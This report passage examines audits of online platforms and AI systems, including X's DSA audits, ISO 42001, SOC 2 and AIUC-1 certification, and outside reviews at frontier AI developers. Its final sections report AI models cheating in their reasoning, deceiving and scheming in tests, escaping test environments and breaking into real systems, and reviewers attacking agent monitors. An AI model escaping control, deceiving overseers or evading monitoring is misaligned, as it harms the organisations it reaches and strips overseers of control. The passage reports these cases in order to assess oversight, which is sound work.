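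FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation and advertising affected these risks. X told the auditors that it had assessed the risks from its use of data in a separate document, but never gave it to them. FTI also criticised X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard and had not considered that leaving the posts up might cause harm.

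X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was still unclear and that the Commission might reach a different conclusion. X hired the accounting firm BDO for the next audit.

X doesn't appear to have explained the change. Albert infers that it wanted an auditor who would withhold judgement. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an association of accounting firms, which had advised auditors to give no conclusion in many cases where a duty was under investigation. FTI had not followed that advice. The inference is plausible, particularly given how auditors in Gujarat behaved when factories could replace them, but companies also change auditors to save money, and some EU audit rules require regular changes. Of the 19 platforms that had published two audits, only X and the Chinese marketplace AliExpress switched auditors, and AliExpress had not received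 a negative conclusion on systemic risk. Pornhub has kept FTI despite a negative rating on protecting children.

BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers the period from late August 2024 to June 2025. It divides X's 75 applicable duties as follows:

| BDO's treatment | Duties |
|---|---|
| Rated positive or positive with comments | 51 |
| Checked only the design of X's procedures, because no relevant case had arisen | 14 |
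| Gave no conclusion, because of the Commission's investigation | 10 |

The ten duties that BDO did not judge included the systemic-risk duties that X had failed when FTI audited it, as well as duties on manipulative design, the public archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. BDO said it couldn't design adequate tests because it had not seen the Commission's evidence or the criteria behind it.

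BDO called its overall opinion "Negative" (Qualified), although it rated no duty negative and the rules it quotes require at least one negative conclusion for an overall negative. It added that without the ten gaps the opinion would have been "positive with comments". Anyone who compares only the overall opinions would think that X had failed two similar audits, when the second contained no negative findings.

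The two firms also disagreed on duties that both assessed. FTI's findings are in *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), a report available on X's website.

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce content rules fairly | X seemed to treat verified accounts and those with many followers differently | Positive |
| Explain moderation in the terms of service | Partly met, with too little detail on algorithms and human review | Positive |
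| Publish a yearly report on moderation | Too little detail on complaints and on the accuracy of automated tools | Positive |

X may have corrected some of these faults between the audits, but BDO's tests were unlikely to show it. For the first duty, BDO treated enforcement as fair if X followed its own policies. It made inquiries and read the published rules, but doesn't list any test of a sample of actual decisions. For the third duty, the law requires X to publish the likely error rate of its automated tools. BDO confirmed that X had published information about these tools, but doesn't mention checking for error rates. On the terms of service, BDO wrote that X had "partially complied", but put this under the heading "Positive" and made no recommendation. This may be a drafting mistake that nobody corrected before publication.

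On 5 December 2025, shortly after BDO's report appeared, the Commission fined X €120 million for poor advertising transparency and a verification badge that misled users. BDO had declined to judge X on either subject because of the investigation. Neither audit can have prompted the case, because the Commission opened it before FTI started work. The Commission also bases its decisions on its own legal findings. Albert asks whether officials still use FTI's findings in the separate investigation of systemic risk, which the fine did not settle. The US government has since announced that it will join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

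In late 2025 and early 2026, people used X's chatbot, Grok, to undress and sexualise real people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, estimates that users created and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X. She regards the Commission's investigation as a test of the rules on systemic risk. BDO's last audit before the scandal had given no opinion on whether X was assessing and reducing such risks. A negative opinion would have given the Commission and the public a more recent warning, though it might not have prevented the abuse, since X had ignored the previous one.

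### The accounting firms' position

Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann predicted much of this in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, a few months before the first reports appeared. They argued that the EU had left accounting firms and their clients to decide between themselves what a good audit is.

The Big Four accounting firms already audited nearly all the large American companies in the S&P 500 index, 497 of 500 in 2017. After the first draft of its detailed rules, the Commission added a sentence clarifying that a company's financial auditor could also do its DSA audit. Terzis and his colleagues doubted that a firm with a valuable accounting contract would readily publish a negative report on Google's or Meta's recommender system.

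The rules also let the platform propose its own benchmarks. An auditor who thinks a benchmark is too weak can say so in a comment and still give a positive conclusion. Over several years, the auditor and the client may come to share undemanding standards, and a platform that finds its auditor too demanding can look for another. Article 37(5) also allows an auditor to leave out anything it could not audit, as long as it explains why. Accountants are used to procedures they can standardise and repeat, so Terzis and his colleagues expected them to rely on this provision for the hardest social questions.

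The first audits confirmed the prediction about benchmarks. EY used Facebook's own definitions in its Facebook audit. Its contract with Meta excluded legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no instance where EY had interpreted the Act itself. For example, Facebook had decided that a user "frequently" posts illegal content after seven violations in a year, and is then blocked for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly generous, but he welcomes the audits' making such definitions public.

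Auditors also skipped some duties, mainly those the Commission was investigating. EY left out 14 of Facebook's and KPMG six of TikTok's. The prediction about negative reports was only half right. The big accounting firms signed most of the negative overall opinions in the first round, but a platform can receive one for a single minor fault, so the auditor loses little goodwill by giving one. The firms gave no negative conclusions on systemic risk, where one would have hurt most. They usually checked whether the platform had a documented procedure for assessing risks, but seldom whether its assessments were correct.

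The firms defend the gaps by saying that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects they also fear being sued if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel answers that the Act makes no explicit exception for duties under investigation, and that EY itself reported full cooperation from Facebook. His answer is stronger, because any auditor works with incomplete evidence and can state what her opinion rests on. FTI also showed that an auditor could reach a conclusion while the Commission was still investigating.

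The firms have a better case on benchmarks. The Commission's rules tell platforms to supply them. Holznagel thinks this covers ways of measuring rather than the meaning of the law, but he admits that the wording is ambiguous. BDO warns that different, equally acceptable methods can produce very different results. KPMG found that the systemic-risk duties were among those auditors commented on most, and concluded that everyone needed more guidance. An auditor who invents a strict standard for "serious harm to elections" may only be replacing the platform's politics with her own.

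Accountants can also claim more consistent working methods. In the first round, 17 of the 19 audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than financial accounts. KPMG found it unclear what standard the auditors of X and Wikipedia had used to reach reasonable assurance. FTI wrote that it had no single policy for managing quality and relied on reviews by senior staff. Annabell also thinks FTI misread the advertising duty when it criticised X for not detecting undisclosed advertisements, since the law only requires platforms to let users disclose them. KPMG competes with FTI for this work, but its point about standards is fair. However, BDO followed ISAE 3000 and still did not report testing how X enforced its rules.

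### What platforms did with the recommendations

The replies that platforms have to publish show some practical effect. Annabell lists four for the duty on influencers' advertising:

| Platform | Recommendation | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Keep a list of every place where paid posts can appear | Promised one by the end of 2024 |
| TikTok | Assess and strengthen the IT controls behind the disclosure tool | Agreed |
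| YouTube | Let people declare paid content when they upload a video in the mobile app | Agreed, while maintaining that it already complied |
| X | Add a label for commercial content | Refused, citing the auditor's positive conclusion |

Users would notice YouTube's change, whereas Facebook's and TikTok's mainly make the next audit easier. Most recommendations on systemic risk also mainly make the next audit easier. Platforms must assess the risks of any feature that could have a critical impact before they launch it. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, but did not name any feature that the companies should have assessed.

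Platforms make promises in these replies, and outsiders can't always tell whether they keep them. BDO audited X but gave no assurance on the reply that X published alongside the audit. The next year's auditor may test the same duty, but perhaps differently. KPMG saw overall improvement in the handling of reports about illegal content from 2024 to 2025, but little evidence that fixes had lasted.

The Commission has obtained larger concessions directly. TikTok made binding commitments on advertising transparency, including a better public archive of advertisements. By January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations, but had concluded only three, one with a fine and two with commitments. It has since fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

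Platforms began publishing the third round of audits in late 2026. Auditors must now also cover a code of conduct on disinformation for platforms that have signed it, and can use the Commission's new guidelines to judge how well platforms protect children. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI gave Pornhub a negative rating on child protection for the second year in a row. Pornhub still refuses to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that checks would endanger adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument, but only the Commission can overrule the company.

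## What ISO 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1 certificates verify

Most businesses that buy AI software see only a certificate or report that the seller obtained voluntarily, which is less detailed than the audits of the EU's large platforms. A seller can have its AI management certified against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, hire an accounting firm to write a SOC 2 report on its controls, or have an AI agent tested under a newer scheme called AIUC-1. All three involve second-party audits, because the seller chooses and pays the auditor.

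Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI agent that answers patients' phone calls and books appointments, and the seller offers all three documents. The hospital would learn something different from each.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. In the first stage, an auditor reviews the system's design on paper. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a certifier, lists the documents involved, including the AI policy, the risk assessment, internal audit records and the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the company has chosen and explains why it left out others. In the second stage, the auditor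 checks whether the company follows its documented procedures. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit every year.

The hospital can infer from this that the seller has a working procedure for finding and handling AI risks, but not that the phone agent works, because the standard doesn't require the auditor to test it. The seller might have recorded that the agent sometimes books patients into the wrong clinic, judged the risk acceptable and documented its reasons, which could satisfy the standard even if the hospital would find the risk unacceptable.

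The hospital also has to trust the certifier. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, assesses certifiers against a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which among other things forbids them to sell consultancy on management systems. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes a newer standard with extra requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, meant to make them more competent and consistent. Accounting firms are among those seeking accreditation. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reported Aprio's accreditation in July 2026.

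Accreditation gives the hospital some protection against a certifier that is incompetent or has a conflict of interest, but it doesn't widen the certificate's scope. If the seller had only its research department certified, the hospital would learn little about customer support from even an excellent audit.

### SOC 2 and the accountant's report

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on an organisation's controls, so it isn't strictly a certificate. The criteria come from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. Every report covers security, and the client can choose to add availability, processing accuracy, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a stated period, often three months to a year, and lists any exceptions.

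The hospital can therefore learn more from reading a Type 2 report than from a one-page certificate. The report has no formal expiry date, but it covers only a past period. If that period ended in June and the hospital signs a contract in December, the report contains no evidence about the months in between.

A SOC 2 report may also miss risks specific to AI. For example, an accountant can confirm that only authorised staff have access to the appointments database without testing whether the agent can be persuaded to reveal its contents. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that such agent-specific risks fall outside SOC 2's scope. The AICPA is revising its criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*) and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's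 *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

### AIUC-1 and the tested agent

AIUC-1 applies to a particular agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in mid-2025 with more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. An auditor examines evidence such as the agent's permissions and the company's response to failed tests. Testers also attack the agent. *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by Mindgard, which sells AI security tests, describes a library of more than 5,000 scenarios, including attempts to extract data or misuse the agent's tools. Many are variations on the same attack, so the number of distinct attacks is smaller.

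Accounts of AIUC-1 disagree about who does the testing. Zeltser writes that AIUC runs the tests while the auditor collects evidence and writes the report, but Mindgard says the auditor is responsible for the tests. Both say that AIUC accredits the auditors, so the scheme has no outside accreditation body.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent has to pass further technical tests every quarter, which suits software that changes quickly. In January 2026 AIUC revised dozens of requirements and added a large set for voice agents, so our hospital should ask whether the seller's certificate predates these changes. It should also ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. According to Mindgard, AIUC has published no procedure for handling a failed quarterly test.

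Some AIUC-1 controls don't require a test. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists two under which a company can "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse and cyberattacks. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society controls, which documents alone may satisfy.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 Type 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Requirements for managing AI in an organisation | The AICPA's criteria for security and any other chosen categories | More than 50 controls for AI agents |
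| Evidence | Documents, records and daily practice | Tests of the organisation's controls | Documents, plus simulated attacks on the agent |
| Issuer | A certification body, usually accredited | A licensed accounting firm | AIUC |
| Period | Three years, with yearly checks | A stated past period | 12 months, with quarterly tests |
| What a customer may infer | The organisation has working procedures for AI risks | The controls worked during that period, apart from any listed exceptions | The named agent met the controls and passed its tests at the time |

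The examinations behind a seller's three certificates may overlap. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation to audit under AIUC-1, points out that companies can reuse controls they set up for ISO 42001. The same firm may also conduct all three audits. Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited, also sells SOC reports and ISO certifications, so a client unhappy with one result could take several contracts elsewhere.

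### KPMG's certificate, from scope to announcement

In 2026 KPMG became the first of the Big Four accounting firms to obtain an AIUC-1 certificate. The certificate covers one agent, aIQ Capture, which interviews KPMG professionals by voice and summarises what they know for use in client work and elsewhere. CFO Dive reports that the agent underwent more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to make it invent facts, produce harmful content or follow hidden instructions. KPMG said the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

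That leaves open how many minor faults they found, or how often the agent fails in ordinary use. Even if all 900 tests had been a random sample of real conversations, and the agent had passed every one, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1 in 300:

$$(1-r)^{900} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.33\%$$

Here *r* is the highest failure rate at which the agent would still have a 5% chance of passing all 900 tests. Over 10,000 interviews, that rate would mean about 33 failures. The real tests were deliberate attacks, so they probably covered dangerous situations better than a random sample would, but nobody can convert their results into a failure rate for normal use.

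KPMG accurately announced that it had an AIUC-1 certified "AI capability", but a client could easily read this as a statement about KPMG's AI in general. The certificate doesn't cover the firm's other agents or the advice its staff give after reading a summary. KPMG had also obtained an ISO 42001 certificate in November 2025, which concerns its governance of AI and doesn't show that any particular agent is reliable.

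Aisha Tahirkheli, who oversees responsible AI at KPMG's US firm, made more cautious claims than many sellers. She told CFO Dive that the certificate was evidence of rigour but did not eliminate risk, and that not every agent needed one.

Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, announced that its AIUC-1 certificate "validates" that its agents "operate safely in the high-stakes engagement environments" where accountants work. Tests can show that a certain version of an agent resisted certain attacks, but not that it will operate safely for every accounting firm, since firms connect it to different files and give it different permissions. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", and that the seller decides which agent, tools and data to submit. Buyers would therefore have to compare the audited configuration with the one they plan to use.

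### The AICPA and AIUC join forces

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

The combination makes sense for the hospital because the accountant can examine who has access to patient records, while the testers try to trick the agent into disclosing them. The accountant's involvement also gives a young certification scheme the backing of an established profession.

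But the SOC 2 report and the AIUC-1 certificate can differ in scope. The report might cover the seller's whole cloud service over the past year, while the certificate covers only the agent that answers calls in English. A hospital that buys the Spanish version would then have evidence about the cloud service but not about the agent it bought. Desai, whose firm, Schellman, sells these assessments, praises the joint offering but warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement.

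### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, allegations against Delve, an American start-up, cast doubt on the credibility of SOC 2. Delve, which investors had valued at $300 million, sold software that helped companies gather evidence for SOC 2 reports and for ISO 27001, an information-security standard. In *Delve* (2026), the pseudonymous DeepDelver accused the company of fabricating evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms merely signed. The allegations concern security compliance in general, not AI certificates.

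DeepDelver relied partly on a leaked spreadsheet. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the investigation found that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, with the same grammatical errors and nonsensical descriptions under different company names. Accountants reuse standard wording, but shared mistakes are harder to explain if somebody examined each company separately. Shared wording alone wouldn't prove that the clients lacked the controls.

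Delve denied the accusations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), it said that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. Delve offered customers free repeat audits by other firms. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, it also removed auditing firms it considered substandard from its network, and its co-founder Karun Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. The MIT student newspaper The Tech (2026) reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator dropped Delve. These responses do not establish whether anyone fabricated evidence.

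If responsibility lies with the auditors, as Delve argues, customers depend on whoever checks the auditors' work. The AICPA requires firms in its peer-review programme to have another firm review their accounting and auditing work once every three years, according to its *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A careless firm could issue many reports between reviews. Journal of Accountancy notes that the AICPA's peer review board has given reviewers guidance on the risks of SOC 2 work. Zeltser blames careless auditing on competition for repeat business, in which auditors promise to be "fast and easy", and expects auditors to face the same pressure under AIUC-1.

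### Would an insurer want a stricter audit?

AIUC responds to this pressure with insurance. Fortune (2025) reported that the company planned from its launch to combine insurance, audits and certification. In February 2026, AIUC announced a policy for the voice-software company ElevenLabs that covers financial losses from made-up answers and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

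An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes loses money if it believes a flattering audit. Suppose a thorough audit costs $30,000 more than a superficial one and leads to fixes that cut the yearly chance of a $5 million loss from 2% to 1%. The audit is worth the money to whoever pays a share *s* of the loss if

$$s \times (0.02 - 0.01) \times \$5{,}000{,}000 > \$30{,}000$$

The left side comes to $50,000 for an insurer that pays the whole loss, so the insurer should want the thorough audit. It comes to only $5,000 for a company that bears a tenth of the loss, so the company saves money by choosing the superficial audit.

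AIUC's founders say that losses on certified agents would hit the company directly, Zeltser reports. But Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. Partners such as Beazley provide the capital and pay the claims, while AIUC designs the policies, sets prices and earns commission. Some of that commission may depend on the size of the losses. If so, AIUC has a reason to avoid bad risks, but a weaker one than the insurer that pays the claims.

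AIUC also profits from selling certificates. It writes the criteria, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells insurance to companies that hold them. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings, where companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is a fair warning, but the rating agencies did not insure the investments they rated. AIUC may lose some of its commission if the agents it certifies and insures cause large losses.

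Even an insurer that bears all the insured losses has less reason to demand good audits when those losses are rare. If an insurer has 200 clients, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year, it can expect one claim every 50 years. It would earn premiums for decades without learning whether its auditors were any good. A limit on cover weakens the incentive further, because an insurer that owes at most $10 million for a $500 million disaster has little reason to spend money preventing the other $490 million in losses.

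Losses may also be correlated, because many companies build agents on the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the failures are unrelated, it can expect about ten claims a year and plan for them. But one new attack might work against every agent. The average yearly loss could still be $10 million if the clients lost nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. An insurer with $100 million in assets could pay only a tenth of that before going bankrupt, so it has less reason to prevent the disaster than the size of the loss suggests.

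An insurer can refuse to cover a risk it can't judge. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* compares AI with shipping, where insurers withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026 and made the journey too risky for shipowners. Excluding AI risks would also remove insurers' motive to check AI systems. An insurer that excludes discrimination claims, for example, has no financial reason to check whether a hiring agent is biased.

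The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making liability insurance compulsory, so that insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments of AI developers. But insurers would want accurate audits of catastrophic risks only if the law also required broad cover and made insurers hold enough capital to pay claims.

Insurance claims records might eventually show whether certified agents cause fewer losses. For now, Zeltser and Mindgard both judge AIUC-1 by its design and incentives, and neither offers direct evidence that it prevents incidents. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified agents could mislead, because early customers were mostly large companies with strong security teams, which might have had fewer incidents without a certificate. AIUC's own records may not help much if it insures only agents it has certified, since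 they would include no uncertified agents for comparison.

### When the EU lets providers assess themselves

These certificates are voluntary, and an AIUC-1 certificate doesn't by itself prove compliance with the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires a conformity assessment for systems it classes as high-risk. This is a check before sale that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. The provider can often do the assessment itself. When the law requires an outside assessor, it is usually a "notified body", which a national authority has approved.

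| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Most uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face identification | The provider, if it fully applies the EU's harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise an outside body |
| AI in products such as medical devices, machinery and lifts | Generally an outside body, under the rules for that product |

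A public market-surveillance authority replaces the notified body for biometric systems intended for the police or immigration authorities. In a self-assessment, which this report defines as a first-party audit, the provider reviews its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Providers should check the Act's current text before relying on the original dates.

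The legal scholar Lilian Edwards has argued that self-assessment doesn't provide enough oversight, even with monitoring after a product goes on sale. *Addressing the regulatory gap* builds on her argument, adding that the Act, unlike the Digital Services Act, gives outside researchers no right to the data they would need to check a provider's work. It calls for such access at least for high-risk systems.

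Self-assessment makes sense for some products because providers know their systems best, and requiring an outsider for every system could cause long delays when qualified assessors are scarce. But it is odd that an employer in New York needs an outside auditor to calculate its hiring tool's impact ratios, while the company that sells the same tool in Paris may assess it alone, against a much longer list of requirements.

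## Outside reviewers at the leading AI companies

Frontier developers also assess their own models, and they largely decide how much outsiders may check. According to Brundage and colleagues, a developer that shares non-public information usually does so under a private contract and has a large say in the timing, scope and publication of the work. Much of the public record of outside reviews comes from METR, a Californian non-profit. It takes no money from the developers but works under agreements with them, so its reviews fall between second-party and third-party audits.

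### Tests, reviews and placements

In a pre-release test, outsiders examine a model before the public can use it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its test of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR had an AI system read GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. The system found many cases of cheating, but METR concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. METR has since published summaries of its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Apollo Research does similar work on deception.

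Government institutes also test models, at public expense. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off. AISI can publish its findings but has no legal power to stop a release.

Outsiders who review a risk report examine the developer's argument that its models are safe enough. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When METR (2026) later reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6, it also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to about two dozen questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less information when they reviewed the August 2026 report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

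In a placement, outside reviewers work inside the company. In a project published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Another METR employee and one from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff lasting access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like". They have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

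Two other projects had their own terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) of whether AI agents inside the companies could escape control. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how narrow that investigation was.

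| Work | What the reviewers could examine | Time | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies | Internal models and their raw reasoning | A one-month assessment period | Companies approved what METR disclosed |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation | Seven agreed questions; no use of the main model involved | Six days | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
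| METR's October 2026 review | Anthropic's internal risk report | "Relatively lightweight" | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Internal tools and information | Continuing | No veto, but some redactions |

None of these arrangements let the reviewers delay or block a release. They could at most publish criticism, and in October's review Anthropic could have vetoed even that. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company gave up this veto for the new team.

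### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the resulting risk of catastrophe from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The argument takes up about 60 of the 186 pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Its main steps are:

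1. The models are unlikely to be very good at causing harm covertly.
2. The kinds of misalignment that Anthropic knows about would probably do little harm.
3. The models are unlikely to be severely misaligned in ways that Anthropic hasn't noticed.
4. Monitoring, restricted environments and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from most of what remains.

Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

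Some invented numbers show how a reviewer can accept the conclusion and reject most of the argument. Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model is dangerously misaligned at 5%, the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe at 2%, and the chance that the safeguards would then fail at 10%:

$$0.05 \times 0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.0001 = 0.01\%$$

A reviewer who trusts only the estimate of the model's capabilities can say only that the risk is at most 2%. She may still call that low, but her upper limit is 200 times the developer's figure. That limit will also rise as the models become more capable, unless the evidence on alignment and safeguards improves. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

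The internal version of the risk report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the fourth step.

Readers of the review learn which conclusion the withheld examples support, but they can't judge how serious the examples are or whether METR interpreted them correctly. Similarly, METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report and could not compare it with the underlying records. If Anthropic had overlooked a failure of its monitoring, METR would have had little chance of noticing.

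Anthropic neither vetoed the review nor redacted any of it. METR made small changes to the wording and methodology after Anthropic commented, but says it changed no conclusions. Anthropic had announced the six-person team five days before the review came out. Jurkovic and colleagues expected later reviews to have different terms. The new terms give METR a way to check Anthropic's account against internal evidence, but do not strengthen the monitoring.

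### More access and more redactions

Two weeks later METR published a much deeper examination, which covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speed-up matters for safety because a developer whose models improve faster has less time to notice and correct dangerous behaviour. METR had the private version of the risk report and a large amount of other internal data.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this risk.

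*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private reports. In the public report, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two, while its central estimate in the private report was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

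METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

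So METR knew far more than in October, but its readers had less of the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had already explained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) why this is a problem. She argues that outside scientists should have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, not their judgement on hard scientific questions, because otherwise nobody can tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one. She also doubts that developers' claims about losing control of AI are precise enough yet for anyone to "verify", and would prefer evaluators to spend their time producing new evidence.

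Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious in this case. If publishing the details of faster research helped competitors speed up too, the report could increase the risk it was meant to measure. Cotra wants developers to learn from one another's published evidence, but her examples are safety practices such as monitoring, which do not raise this problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary to the public. At least someone other than the auditor and the company's managers could then check whether the summary was fair.

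### What changed after outside reviews

The best-known recommendation against a release came in 2025, when Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even for internal use, because it deceived and schemed so often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the problem. The version Apollo tested was still in development, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have released it without Apollo's advice.

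An outside review also uncovered a serious incident before the reviewers had read the evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the test environment, and a faulty configuration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did.

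In August, Anthropic staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that an earlier search had missed, and it contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic discovered the fourth break-in and widened its search because an outsider was going to see the files.

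AISI's test of Mythos 5 had consequences for both the developer and the tester. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and did things that affected real people and organisations, as described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced changes to the company's practices, but these responded both to AISI's report and to the three incidents Anthropic had found, so the effect of the report alone is unclear.

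METR says the three-week placements at Anthropic and OpenAI both uncovered new weaknesses in the companies' monitoring. A security team can fix a specific weakness more easily than it can act on a general opinion about risk. But outsiders would need a repeat test to know whether the fixes worked.

Other reviews mainly changed what Anthropic wrote. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to resemble the later one.

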